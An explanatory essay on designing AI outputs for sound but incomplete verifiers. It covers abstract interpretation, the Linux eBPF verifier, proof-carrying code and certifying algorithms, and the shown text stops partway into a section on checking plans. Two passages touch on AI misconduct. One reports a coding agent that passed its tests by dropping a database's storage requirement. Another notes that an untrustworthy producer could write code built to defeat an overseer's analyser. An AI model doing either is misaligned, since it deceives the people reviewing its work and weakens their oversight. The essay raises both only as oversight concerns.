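# Designing AI outputs for incomplete verifiers that may abstain

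## What is an incomplete verifier, and why would an overseer rely on one?

A verifier is a procedure that checks an output, such as a computer program or a mathematical proof, against a precise statement of its requirements. Some verifiers are sound but incomplete, which means they never accept a wrong output but often can't decide whether a right one is correct. They matter for the oversight of AI because AI systems now write a great deal of code, plans and mathematics that nobody reads closely. One proposal is to keep the verifier simple and train the AI system it checks, called the producer, to write outputs that the verifier can decide.

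Much of the overseer's problem is the volume of work to review. Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that engineering directors began in January 2026 to describe review instead of coding as the bottleneck in building software. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a fleet of AI agents can produce more patches, but the capacity to review them does not grow with it. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes programmers moving from writing code to supervising it, and sometimes to passively accepting code they have barely looked at. Those who do check the work mostly do it by hand, using methods that *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) calls tedious.

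The work is also getting harder. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A person reading one line a second, without sleep, would need more than six months to read it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which is short, and programs checked everything else. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independently written checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

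*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), written some months earlier, argues that machine-written proofs only move the difficulty. If a proof is short enough to inspect, people could have verified the result informally; if it is too long, they have to trust the AI system they meant to evaluate. The Riemann proof is evidence against this. Nobody had to trust its producer, because people could rely on several separate checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. The paper also warns that the statement being proved may be the wrong one, and the checkers do not address that problem.

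### A program and its specification

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a program that returns the largest number in a list of whole numbers as an example for Verus, a verifier for code in the programming language Rust. The program stores the first number as *max*, goes through the rest in order, and replaces *max* whenever it finds a larger number.

Suppose a program takes a list of numbers and returns the largest, *max*. Its specification, the precise statement of what it must satisfy, has three clauses: the list contains at least one number, every number in the list is at most *max*, and some number in the list equals *max*. Without the last clause, which is easy to leave out, a program that always returned the largest number the machine can hold would meet the specification.

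Some tasks have no specification like this. Albarghouthi (2021) observes in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat in a photograph. People who verify neural networks therefore settle for narrower properties, such as that a small change to the image does not change the answer.

Wilf and colleagues give the standard definitions in terms of sets. For a given specification, let *Y* be the set of programs that meet it and *Z* the set of programs the verifier accepts.

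- The verifier is sound if *Z* ⊆ *Y*: everything it accepts meets the specification.
- It is complete if *Y* ⊆ *Z*: it accepts everything that meets the specification.

A verifier can be perfectly sound by accepting nothing, or perfectly complete by accepting everything. An overseer therefore needs to know a sound verifier's coverage, the share of outputs on which it gives a verdict. It abstains on the rest, either by returning "unknown" or by running out of time.

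### Why no verifier decides everything

Better engineering cannot produce a verifier that is both sound and complete for programs in general. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that no general method can decide which programs have a given property if some programs have it, others lack it, and it concerns only what a program does, not how its text reads. For example, no general method can decide whether a program returns the largest number in any list it is given, although a simple scan can determine whether the program's text contains a loop.

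The list program shows why. Suppose the specification also requires the program to finish, and a verifier always gives the correct answer. For any program *A* and any input, we could write a new program that runs *A* on that input, discards the result, and then finds the largest number in its list. This new program meets the specification if *A* eventually stops, but fails if *A* runs forever, because it never returns anything. We could therefore use the verifier to determine whether *A* stops. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can determine this for all programs, so such a verifier cannot exist.

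An automatic verifier for general programs must fail on some of them in one of three ways: it accepts a program that breaks the specification, does not accept one that meets it, or never finishes. The first failure makes the verifier unsound, and the second makes it incomplete. In practice, people run verifiers with a time limit, so the third failure becomes a form of incompleteness. An overseer who insists on soundness therefore has to tolerate abstentions.

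Strictly, the theorem concerns idealised programs with unlimited memory. A real machine has finitely many possible inputs, so a verifier could in principle try them all, but this is impractical because a list of just ten 32-bit numbers can take 2^320 values.

Rice mentions in passing that special methods will exist for particular functions. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but a verifier might still decide every program of some restricted kind, or every program that comes with enough help. Most neural networks, for example, are restricted in that they have no open-ended loops. Albarghouthi describes "complete" methods that either prove or disprove a property of such a network, and approximate methods that may do neither. The approximate methods use abstract interpretation to reason about whole sets of inputs at once, but they lose some precision.

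In the list program, Verus cannot infer what stays true while the loop runs, so the programmer helps by stating that at every step, *max* is at least as large as each number checked so far and is one of those numbers. These statements are called loop invariants, the most common kind of proof annotation. Without them, the program behaves the same way and is still correct, but Verus does not accept it. Wilf and colleagues describe annotation as turning a program that lies in *Y* but outside *Z* into one inside *Z*.

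### Tests compared with sound verifiers

Most programmers check code by running it on examples. A test suite is also a verifier, but with the opposite faults. If a test fails and its expected answer was right, the program is wrong, and the failing input is the evidence. If every test passes, we still know little about how the program handles inputs that nobody tried. Wilf and colleagues give an extreme example in which a program is supposed to recognise prime numbers and the only test uses the number 3. A program that checks only whether its input equals 3 will pass.

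Even a large test suite can miss a rare error. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, calculate how likely this is when tests are drawn at random. If a program is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, it passes *k* independent tests with probability (1 − ε)^*k*. With one bad input in ten thousand and a thousand tests, that is about 0.905, so the faulty program passes about nine times in ten. Programmers don't choose tests at random, and a good suite catches known kinds of error much more often than the formula suggests. Even so, an arithmetic overflow remained in Java's standard binary search for nearly a decade because no test used a large enough array. And when researchers added tests to HumanEval, a popular set of coding problems, about a third of the previously passing solutions failed.

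Those were accidents, but a producer that optimises for passing tests can go wrong more systematically. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement that it store data. The program passed its tests. A sound verifier would not have accepted it if the specification required storage, but might have if the specification left storage out.

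### Two verdicts or three

Wilf and colleagues model their verifier as a function that returns 1 if it accepts a program and 0 otherwise. With only two verdicts, the 0 is ambiguous because it covers both programs that break the specification and programs that meet it but that the verifier could not prove correct. A three-verdict verifier separates these cases. It accepts the program, refutes it (typically with a counterexample), or abstains.

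Three candidates for the list program illustrate the difference. Suppose the only test is the list 3, 1, 2, with 3 as the expected answer.

| Candidate | Meets the specification? | Test | Two-verdict verifier | Three-verdict verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loop with its invariants | Yes | Pass | Accept | Accept |
| The same loop without them | Yes | Pass | Reject | Abstain |
| A program that returns the first number | No | Pass | Reject | Refute, with the list 1, 2 |

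In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write security software in SPARK, a restricted form of the Ada language designed to be easy to analyse. When the verifier left a check unproved, the agent had to work out why. The possible causes included a real bug, a missing contract, a weak loop invariant and a limitation of the prover, and only a real bug calls for changing what the program does. A person or a training process that sees only "rejected" may punish a correct program, and Wilf and colleagues chose their training method partly to avoid this.

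Amrollahi and colleagues built a pipeline that gives undecided programs a separate verdict, and counted how often it did so. A language model wrote a Lean function to meet a given specification. If the function passed its tests, the same model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct and, if those failed, up to 50 to prove it wrong. On the Verina benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 142 functions that passed the tests, and the pipeline proved 29 of them correct, or about 20 percent. On VeriBench, a harder benchmark, it proved 1 of 60. GPT-5.1 did about as well, with 35 of 136 on Verina and 1 of 44 on VeriBench. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so these figures are out of date.

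The pipeline refuted none of the functions. Either the undecided functions were correct or the models could not find and prove a counterexample, and the counts do not show which. The checker, Lean, was not the obstacle to getting a proved program, because every task came with a reference solution and a Lean proof that it was correct.

### Fitting the producer to the verifier

Coverage depends on the producer as well as the verifier. Rice's theorem limits what a verifier can do across all possible programs, but an overseer only has to deal with the programs a particular producer writes. If that producer sticks to programs the verifier can decide, and supplies the annotations or proofs the verifier needs, coverage can be high even though the verifier is no more complete than before. The approach examined here is to keep the verifier simple enough to trust and train the producer to write programs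 it can decide.

Overseers can also improve the verifier to some extent, so that it copes with more of what the producer writes. But a more elaborate verifier has more places for bugs, and a bug there can undermine every acceptance. Improving the producer carries less of this risk, since a sound verifier will not accept the producer's mistakes. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) makes this argument for proofs written by language models. If the model invents nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again, and the checker is a small piece of code that people have verified.

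Philipp's project gives some idea of how this works in practice, although it involved no training. Instead, a file of instructions and the verifier's error messages guided the agents. The verifier proved 49,280 obligations, the individual logical claims behind its acceptances. Partway through, Philipp switched from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and saw no change in quality, as one would hope if the assurance comes from the verifier. But in one program the agent swapped two fields used to derive an encryption key, and the verifier still proved every obligation because nobody had written the correct order into the specification.

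An incomplete verifier could improve oversight by letting people focus their limited attention on specifications and on the outputs it leaves undecided. They could rely on the verifier's acceptance for the rest, provided that the specification describes what they want.

The other is lost capability. A producer that must remain checkable may leave unsolved some problems it could otherwise solve, or choose a slower program because the faster one is hard to prove correct. It also has to write more. In CompCert, a C compiler whose developers proved it correct, the proofs have eight times as many lines as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). An overseer who accepts only what the verifier accepts will also throw away good work. In the Verina experiment with Claude Opus 4.6, that policy would have discarded 113 functions that had passed all their tests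 and that Amrollahi and colleagues consider plausibly correct.

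## How does a sound verifier decide, and why does it fail on correct programs?

Many sound verifiers for programs use abstract interpretation, a method that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. Such a verifier, usually called a static analyser, works out a rough description of the values each variable could hold at each point, without running the program on actual inputs. It then checks whether every value that fits the description is safe. The analyser is sound because the description includes every value that can occur. The description usually also includes some values that can't occur, and the analyser fails on a correct program when any of these is unsafe.

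### Running a program on descriptions

An interval, one of the simplest descriptions of a number, gives its smallest and largest possible values. Giacobazzi, Logozzo and Ranzato (2015), in *Analyzing Program Analyses*, note that intervals remain popular because they take little computation and can still prove that a program has no arithmetic overflows or out-of-bounds array accesses.

The analyser goes through the program one instruction at a time and does to intervals what the program would do to numbers. If *x* lies in [1, 4] and the program adds 10, the new interval is [11, 14]. The general rules for addition and subtraction are:

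- [*a*, *b*] + [*c*, *d*] = [*a* + *c*, *b* + *d*]
- [*a*, *b*] − [*c*, *d*] = [*a* − *d*, *b* − *c*]

The smallest possible difference is the smallest first number minus the largest second number, which is why *d* is subtracted from *a*. Every such rule must produce an interval that contains every result the real operation could give. If all the rules do this, the whole analysis is sound.

When the program tests a variable, the analyser narrows that variable's interval on each branch. If *x* lies in [0, 20] and the program tests whether *x* > 12, one branch continues with [13, 20] and the other with [0, 12]. Where branches rejoin, the analyser merges their intervals into the smallest interval that covers both. For example, [0, 3] and [7, 9] become [0, 9], which includes 4, 5 and 6 although *x* can't take those values.

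Loops are harder because a loop may run millions of times or an unknown number of times. The analyser looks for an interval that holds at the top of the loop however often the loop has run. This interval is a loop invariant, like the ones the programmer had to write by hand for Verus, but the analyser finds it automatically.

Suppose a counter starts at 0 and a loop adds 1 to it while it is below 1,000. The counter's interval at the top of the loop is [0, 0] at first, then [0, 1], then [0, 2], and it would take a thousand rounds to stop growing. If the loop had no fixed limit, the interval might never stop growing. The Cousots solved this with widening, in which the analyser replaces a bound that keeps moving with infinity. The interval becomes [0, ∞), which another round does not change, so the analyser can stop.

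The analyser can then try to recover some precision by going through the loop once more. Only values in [0, 999] pass the loop's test, adding 1 gives [1, 1000], and merging this with the starting value gives [0, 1000]. The loop ends only when the counter is at least 1,000, so the analyser correctly concludes that the counter ends at exactly 1,000. Sometimes the extra pass does not help, and the infinite bound remains.

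Finally, the analyser checks each risky operation. If every value in the interval is safe, it accepts the operation. Otherwise it raises an alarm, which means only that it could not prove the operation safe. An alarm is therefore an abstention, although many tools report it as an error. The alarm is false if the program can never produce the unsafe values in the interval.

### A safe array access that intervals cannot prove

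Consider a short program that uses an array *a* with ten elements, numbered 0 to 9:

```
i = a number from 0 to 9
j = i
d = i - j
return a[d]
```

The program is safe, because *d* is always 0. But the analyser has only the interval [0, 9] for *i* and the same interval for *j*, so the subtraction gives [0 − 9, 9 − 0], or [−9, 9]. The array has no element −9, so the analyser raises an alarm. Both starting intervals are as tight as possible. The analyser fails because it doesn't record that *i* and *j* are equal, so it allows for cases such as *i* = 0 and *j* = 9.

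The producer could rewrite the program. If it can work out that *d* is always 0, it can delete the subtraction and return *a*[0], which is also slightly faster. In a longer program, this takes a good understanding of why the original was safe, and the rewrite may introduce a bug.

It could also keep the subtraction and add a guard, a test that runs just before the access:

```
if 0 <= d and d <= 9: return a[d]
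else: report an error
```

Inside the guarded branch, the analyser narrows [−9, 9] to [0, 9] and accepts the access. The guard takes a little time on every run, even though it never fails. If *i* and *j* could differ after all, the guard would still keep the access safe, but the program might return the wrong element.

The third remedy instead changes the verifier to use the octagon domain, which records limits on the sums and differences of pairs of variables, as well as on each variable alone. After the line *j* = *i*, it records both *i* − *j* ≤ 0 and *j* − *i* ≤ 0, so *d* must be 0 and the original program passes. Octagons take more memory than intervals. Intervals need two numbers per variable, while the standard representation of octagons for *n* variables is a table with 2*n* rows and 2*n* columns. For 100 variables, that is 200 numbers for intervals and 40,000 for octagons.

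### When an analysis loses nothing

Giacobazzi and colleagues study when an analysis avoids this kind of loss. They call an analysis complete for a program if it gives the tightest available description of the program's true results. This is narrower than a verifier's completeness, which concerns all correct programs.

To put it in symbols, let *S* be the set of values before some step of the program, *f*(*S*) the set of values after it, and α(*S*) everything inside the smallest interval that contains *S*. With several variables, α uses one interval for each. The analysis is complete for that step on *S* if

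α(*f*(*S*)) = α(*f*(α(*S*)))

A step passes this test if replacing the exact values with intervals beforehand does not change the interval afterwards. The subtraction *i* − *j* fails. The exact pairs (0, 0), (1, 1) through (9, 9) all give 0, but α replaces them with an interval from 0 to 9 for each variable. Those intervals also allow every other pair of digits, so the results run from −9 to 9.

Loops can fail it too, as two small programs from Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues (2020), in *Abstract Extensionality*, show:

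```
P:  x = 10; while x > 0: x = x - 1
Q:  x = 10; while x > 1: x = x - 2
```

P and Q both finish with *x* = 0. In P, *x* takes every whole value from 10 down to 0, so the interval [0, 10] describes it exactly. The loop ends when *x* is 0 or less, which leaves [0, 0]. In Q, *x* takes only the even values from 10 down to 0, but the smallest interval that covers them is still [0, 10]. This loop ends when *x* is 1 or less, which leaves [0, 1]. If the next line divided by 1 − *x*, the analyser would accept it after P but raise a false alarm after Q.

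The problem in Q is that the true values skip 1 but the interval includes it, and the loop's test then splits the interval right next to 1. Giacobazzi and colleagues prove that only assignments and tests make an analysis incomplete, and that merging branches does not, which they think would surprise many people in the field. A merged interval may contain impossible values, but it is still the smallest interval that covers the true ones, and the extra values cause no errors until a later step depends on them.

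A richer description helps with some programs but is still imprecise for others. If a loop counts *x* down from 9 to 0 while counting *y* up from 0, intervals show only that *y* ends at 0 or more. Octagons can record that *x* + *y* stays equal to 9, so *y* must end at 9. But octagons lose precision on ordinary assignments such as *z* = *x* + *y* or *x* = 2*y*.

Bruni and colleagues prove that for any description that loses some information but can still distinguish some programs, they can construct two programs that compute the same thing but get different results from the analyser. Whether a verifier can decide a program therefore depends on how the program is written as well as on what it does. This dependence on the program's text is also how an analyser can always finish despite Rice's theorem.

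Rewriting a program so that an analyser can't decide it is easier than rewriting it so that the analyser can. For a wide class of descriptions, Bruni and colleagues give a mechanical procedure that turns any program the analyser handles precisely into an equivalent one that causes false alarms. They also prove that, for infinitely many descriptions, no procedure can remove the false alarms from every program. A producer therefore can't rely on a general converter to fix its finished programs. It may do better to write with the analyser in mind, while the reasons for each step are still available.

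The same results matter if the producer is untrustworthy. Bruni and colleagues point out that any computable function can be written as a program that defeats a given analysis of this class, and suggest using such programs to protect code from reverse engineering. A producer could use the same method to stop an overseer's tools from analysing its code. The analyser would still not accept unsafe code, but an overseer who accepted undecided programs would have no protection.

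There is also no general way to tell which programs an analyser handles precisely. Giacobazzi and colleagues show that, for any nontrivial description, no procedure can even list them all. Their rules can prove this precision, called completeness, for some programs. Any alarm on those programs must be genuine, so they propose ranking such alarms above the others.

Some restricted families of programs can be analysed more precisely. In *Monotonicity and the Precision of Program Analysis*, Campion, Dalla Preda and colleagues (2024) prove that monotone programs have a complete analysis for certain inputs and descriptions, including intervals. In the simplest case, a program is monotone if a larger input never gives a smaller output. The smallest and largest inputs then give the smallest and largest outputs, so the ends of the input interval are enough to find the output interval. The proof guarantees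 that a complete analysis exists, but an analyser that works line by line may still lose precision.

### Restricting the code in advance

Industrial analysers also get good results by concentrating on a narrow family of programs. *Abstract Interpretation* reports that tools with very few or no false alarms are in industrial use for specific kinds of program and property. A well-known example is Astrée, which was designed for the flight-control software of Airbus aircraft. That software is written in C and uses neither recursion nor dynamic memory allocation.

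Astrée combines several kinds of description and passes information between them, so a limit found by one can tighten another. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) explains that practical analysers have to approximate this exchange because doing it exactly takes too much computation. These analysers can miss a contradiction between two descriptions, for instance when an interval lies entirely within a gap in the values that the other description allows.

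Programmers can also agree on rules that keep their code easy to analyse. Holzmann (2006), in *The Power of 10*, proposes ten for safety-critical C at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He wanted a short list that a tool could enforce, since most coding standards had more than a hundred rules and little effect on what people wrote. Several of his rules remove features that make analysis hard:

- Programs must not use recursion or jump to arbitrary points. A tool can then work out how much stack memory they need.
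- They must not request memory after they have started up.
- They must not call functions through pointers, because a tool may then be unable to prove that there is no recursion.
- They should use very little conditional compilation, in which settings decide which parts of the text become the program. Ten such settings can produce 1,024 different versions.

The rule about loops goes further and requires every loop to have a fixed upper limit that a tool can easily prove. If the tool can't prove it, the program breaks the rule, even if the loop would stop within the limit. For loops of variable length, such as those that follow a chain of linked records, Holzmann suggests adding an explicit limit and returning an error if the loop exceeds it. This check is a guard, much like the one for *a*[*d*].

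Holzmann's last rule requires programmers to check their code every day with at least one static analyser and to remove all warnings, including false ones. If the analyser cannot analyse some code correctly, they should rewrite that code. His reason is that many developers had dismissed a warning as false and discovered much later that it was right. He reports that developers at the laboratory were trying the rules "with encouraging results", but gives no figures for bugs avoided or time spent.

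Whether such code meets one of Holzmann's rules can depend on which tool checks it. He wants an average of at least two assertions per function, which are checks for conditions that should never happen, but he doesn't count an assertion if a tool can prove that it never fails. If the guard on *d* were an assertion, it would count under an interval analyser but not under one that used octagons, because only the second could prove that it never fails.

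### The Linux eBPF verifier

Many programmers use eBPF, a system that lets them run their own programs inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for example to filter network traffic. Because a faulty program there could crash the machine, an analyser called the eBPF verifier must prove each program safe before the kernel loads it. The verifier can only accept or reject a program, so it rejects any program whose safety it cannot decide.

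The Linux kernel documentation describes how the verifier tracks the range of possible values in each register and stack slot. Vishwanathan and colleagues list five descriptions for each register: four intervals, which cover signed and unsigned numbers of two sizes, and a pattern that marks each bit as 0, 1 or unknown. The verifier also follows each path through the program separately. This loses less precision than merging paths but can take a long time, so the verifier limits program size. *SafeBPF* (2024) gives the limits as 4,096 instructions for ordinary users and one million for privileged ones.

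None of the five descriptions relates one register to another, so safe programs fail for the same reason as the *a*[*d*] example. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a program that writes two blocks of data into an 800-byte buffer. The first block takes up *u* bytes, and the second starts at position *u* and has at most 800 − *u* bytes, so it always ends by byte 800. The verifier has the interval [0, 800] for both the second block's starting position and its length. It adds them to get [0, 1600] and rejects the program. Octagons or similar descriptions could relate the two numbers, but Cai and colleagues consider them impractical inside the kernel because they are slow and would add a lot of code that everyone has to trust.

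It is hard to say how often the verifier rejects safe programs. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, reproduced 235 rejections from programmers' questions, bug reports, code fixes and the kernel's tests. They attribute 191 to bugs in the program and say the other 44, or 19 percent, had correct source code. Developers fixed 18 of those by changing how the program was compiled, 14 by changing its environment and 12 by changing the verifier.

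The sample contains only rejections that someone reported or wrote a test for, so the 19 percent is not a false-alarm rate for eBPF programs in general. It may be too low even for the sample. Zheng and colleagues classified each case by where the repair was made, so a safe program that its developer rewrote to get past the verifier could have counted as a bug. On the other hand, a wrongly configured environment is not a failure of the analysis. If most of the 191 were real bugs, the figures give Holzmann some support, because a programmer who assumed that a rejection was false would usually have been wrong.

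*Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found 72 cases in three large eBPF projects where developers had to work around the verifier's rejection of a safe program. In 27 cases they split up or simplified the program to stay within the verifier's limits. In 22 they changed the source so that the compiler would produce instructions the verifier could follow, or sometimes wrote those instructions by hand. In another 15 they restructured the code to help the verifier keep track of values. The developers of one project outside this sample had designed two programs but had to split them into seven.

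These workarounds make programs harder to understand and maintain, and Jia and colleagues conclude that large extensions should not depend on the verifier. They propose relying instead on Rust's safety rules and additional checks while the program runs. This avoids the false rejections but requires users to trust the Rust compiler and its tools.

Error messages make the work even harder, because they usually report where the verifier stopped, which may be long after the mistake. Zheng and colleagues found that one common message had nine different causes. They built a tool that finds where the verifier lost the fact it needed, and tested it on 75 repair tasks. Qwen3.6 27B, an open language model, fixed 22 programs on its first attempt when given the verifier's raw log and 38 when given the tool's explanation instead.

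Some false rejections are better fixed in the verifier. Vishwanathan and colleagues describe an outage in which valid networking programs failed to load after a machine restarted, cutting off a cluster of computers. They trace such failures to branches that can never run. Suppose the interval for a register is [0, 15], but its bit pattern allows only 15. On a branch taken only for values up to 10, the interval becomes [0, 10], which contradicts the bit pattern, so the program can never take that branch. The verifier had no way to represent an empty set of values, so it kept analyzing the branch. It eventually treated the register as if it could hold any value, and could then reject the program because of code that would never run. Their fix detects the contradiction and skips the branch, adding an average of 1.48 percent overhead.

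Sun (2025), in *bpf*, submitted a design to the kernel's developers that would handle many of the remaining cases without adding octagons to the verifier. When the verifier cannot show that a step is safe, a more powerful program outside the kernel searches for a proof, and the kernel only has to check it. With this design, 403 of 512 previously rejected programs (79 percent) passed without being rewritten.

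## How can code, plans and proofs carry evidence that is easy to check?

In Sun's design for the Linux kernel, an untrusted program searches for a proof and the kernel only has to check it. Necula and Lee (1996) proposed this division of work in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* and called it proof-carrying code. The producer sends each program with a certificate (extra material that makes an output easy to check), in this case a proof that the program is safe. Unlike an abstract interpreter, a proof checker only has to follow the reasons that the producer supplies.

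### Proof-carrying code

The receiver first publishes a safety policy. The policy contains a procedure that turns any program into a logical statement that the program is safe, the inference rules a proof may use, and a precondition listing what the receiver guarantees whenever it runs the program.

The producer applies the procedure to its code, proves the resulting statement, and sends the code and the proof together. The receiver applies the same procedure to the code it receives, checks that the proof establishes the resulting statement, and then runs the code without further checks. The receiver has to derive the statement itself because a producer could otherwise send a dangerous program with a valid proof about a harmless one.

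Necula and Lee give a small example. The kernel keeps a table in which each entry has a tag, followed eight bytes later by some data. A user's program may read both, but may change the data only if the tag is not zero. The kernel puts the address of the entry in *r0* and starts this program, which adds 1 to the data if it is allowed to:

```
r1 = r0 + 8
r0 = memory[r0 + 8]     (the data)
r2 = memory[r1 - 8]     (the tag)
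r0 = r0 + 1
if r2 = 0: stop
memory[r1] = r0
```

The procedure works backwards from the last line. Each read adds a condition that the address is readable, and each write adds a condition that it is writable. If *r0* stands for the address at the start, the proof obligations are:

- *r0* + 8 is readable.
- *r0* + 8 − 8 is readable.
- If the tag at *r0* + 8 − 8 is not zero, *r0* + 8 is writable.

The precondition guarantees that *r0* and *r0* + 8 are readable, and that *r0* + 8 is writable if the tag at *r0* is not zero. The main remaining step is to prove that *r0* + 8 − 8 equals *r0*. Sums on this machine wrap around after the largest 64-bit number, so the proof also uses the precondition that *r0* starts as a valid 64-bit value. The checker, about five pages of C, took 1.4 milliseconds to accept the proof.

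The receiver does not need to know who wrote the program. If someone alters the code on the way, the obligations will usually change and the proof will no longer fit. If the proof still fits, the altered program is safe too. A digital signature would show only where the program came from, not whether it is safe.

The receiver abstains when a check fails, so its coverage depends on how well the producer finds proofs. A producer that can't find a proof can add run-time checks, like the guard on *a*[*d*], which make the proof easier but slow the code somewhat.

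Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that the kernel runs on every incoming network packet to decide whether to pass it to an application. They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language. Their policy let a filter read the packet and use a little scratch memory. It allowed only forward jumps, so every filter had to stop.

| Packets accepted | Instructions | Total size (bytes) | Time to check the proof (ms) |
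|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The total size includes the code, the proof and a table for decoding the proof. The proofs were about three times as large as the code. When the prover worked without help, finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds, thousands of times longer than checking it.

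The proof-carrying filters were also about ten times faster than the Berkeley Packet Filter, the forerunner of eBPF, which was slower because it interpreted each filter and checked its memory accesses as it ran. They were about 25 percent faster than filters made safe by inserting run-time checks into the machine code. The TCP filter's speed made up for the time spent checking its proof after 1,200 packets compared with the interpreter, and after 28,000 compared with the inserted checks. At the roughly 1,000 packets a second that Necula and Lee counted on their network, 28,000 packets take about half a minute.

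None of these filters had a loop. Necula and Lee also tried a checksum routine that did, but had to write its loop invariant by hand. They considered finding invariants the main obstacle to producing proofs automatically for general assembly code. Proofs can also grow exponentially with program length, although theirs did not. The policy covered only safety, so a safe filter that picked out the wrong packets would have passed.

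### Certificates for single answers

Proof-carrying code proves a property of every run of a program, but a user may only need to know that one answer is right. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys algorithms that return a certificate *w* with each output *y*. A checker takes the input *x*, the output *y* and the certificate *w*, and accepts only if *w* proves that *y* is the correct output for *x*. The checker therefore rejects every wrong answer, even if the algorithm is buggy or wrong in principle.

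*An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) traces this way of designing software to a bug. Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher had written a program that decides whether a graph, a set of points joined by lines, can be drawn without lines crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph for which the program had answered no, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. They took days to find the bug, and concluded that a program should justify its answers in a way users can easily check.

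A simpler question about graphs is whether the points can be coloured with two colours so that every line joins points of different colours. If they can, the graph is called bipartite, and the colouring certifies the answer. The checker confirms that the two ends of each line have different colours.

If two colours are not enough, the certificate is an odd cycle, a closed loop with an odd number of lines. Colours must alternate around the loop, so after an odd number of steps the starting point would need both colours. The checker confirms that the lines are in the graph, form a loop, and are odd in number.

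A small change to the usual colouring method produces both certificates. For example, if five points *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and *e* are joined in a ring, the algorithm colours *a* red, its neighbours *b* and *e* blue, and their neighbours *c* and *d* red, and records which point each colour came from. It then finds that the line between *c* and *d* joins two red points. Tracing the colours back gives the paths *c*–*b*–*a* and *d*–*e*–*a*. Together with the line from *c* to *d*, these form an odd cycle of five lines. In larger graphs the two paths may meet before they reach the start, and *Graph colouring algorithms* (2015) describes a version that stops tracing where they meet.

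McConnell and colleagues stress that the user needs to understand only why a graph with an odd cycle can't be two-coloured. The harder fact, that every graph that can't be two-coloured contains an odd cycle, ensures that the algorithm can always supply a certificate. If that fact were false, the algorithm would sometimes have no certificate to supply, but the checker would still never accept a wrong answer.

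Certificates can also show that an answer is the best possible. Suppose a dating service has a list of compatible pairs of clients and wants to arrange as many dates as it can, with each client going on at most one. The certificate gives every client a number. In each compatible pair, either someone has the number 1, or both people have the same number and it is at least 2. If *n*<sub>*i*</sub> clients have the number *i*, the service can arrange at most

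*n*<sub>1</sub> + ⌊*n*<sub>2</sub>/2⌋ + ⌊*n*<sub>3</sub>/2⌋ + …

dates, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Each date uses up either a client numbered 1 or two clients who share a higher number. A schedule with exactly this many dates must therefore be as large as possible.

The checker for this certificate is short, but Alkassar and colleagues report that a published version did not check that nobody has two dates. They rewrote the checker in C and formally proved it correct. Proving the algorithm that finds the schedule correct would have been much harder.

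### Why some answers have no short certificate

With three colours instead of two, a valid colouring still certifies a yes, but nobody knows a short certificate that works for every no, because a no is a claim about every possible colouring. The odd-cycle theorem reduces that claim to finding an odd cycle when there are two colours, but many different patterns can rule out a colouring with three. Four points that are all joined to one another need four colours. So does a ring of five points with a sixth point joined to them all, although no four of those six points are all joined to one another. Many larger graphs need four colours for less obvious reasons.

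Complexity theory gives a reason to expect that some "no" answers in three-colouring lack short certificates. Three-colouring belongs to NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers all have short certificates that a computer can check quickly. Any problem in NP can be translated into three-colouring, so if every "no" answer in three-colouring had a short certificate, every "no" answer in NP would have one too. Most computer scientists doubt that, though nobody has proved it impossible.

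*Graph colouring algorithms* describes a randomised method for three-colouring a graph whose certificates are one-sided in this way. It rules out one colour at random for each point and solves the easier problem that remains. If it finds a colouring, that colouring proves the graph is three-colourable. If it fails, it may just have ruled out the wrong colours, so the run counts as an abstention. On a three-colourable graph with *n* points, a run succeeds with probability at least (2/3)^*n*, but this guarantee is only about 1 in 190,000 for 30 points. Repeated failures make it more likely that no three-colouring exists, but they never prove it.

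For other problems, a certificate for a "no" answer exists but is more complicated. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one gives the other, and the relabelling certifies this. To certify that two graphs are not isomorphic, *A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021) uses a series of rule applications that a simple checker goes through one by one. The paper also notes that proof formats that are easier for logic solvers to generate are harder to check.

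A verifier can often refute a program with one input that produces a wrong result, because that input is a short certificate that the program is faulty. To accept a program, the verifier needs invariants or a long proof, because a certificate of correctness has to cover every input.

### Checking a plan

A plan is a series of actions, each with preconditions that must hold before it and effects that hold afterwards. Suppose an agent has to arrange a room and lunch for a workshop and may spend at most $500.

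| Action | Precondition | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Book the room | None | The room is booked and spending rises by $300 |
| Order lunch | The room is booked | Lunch is ordered and spending rises by $150 |

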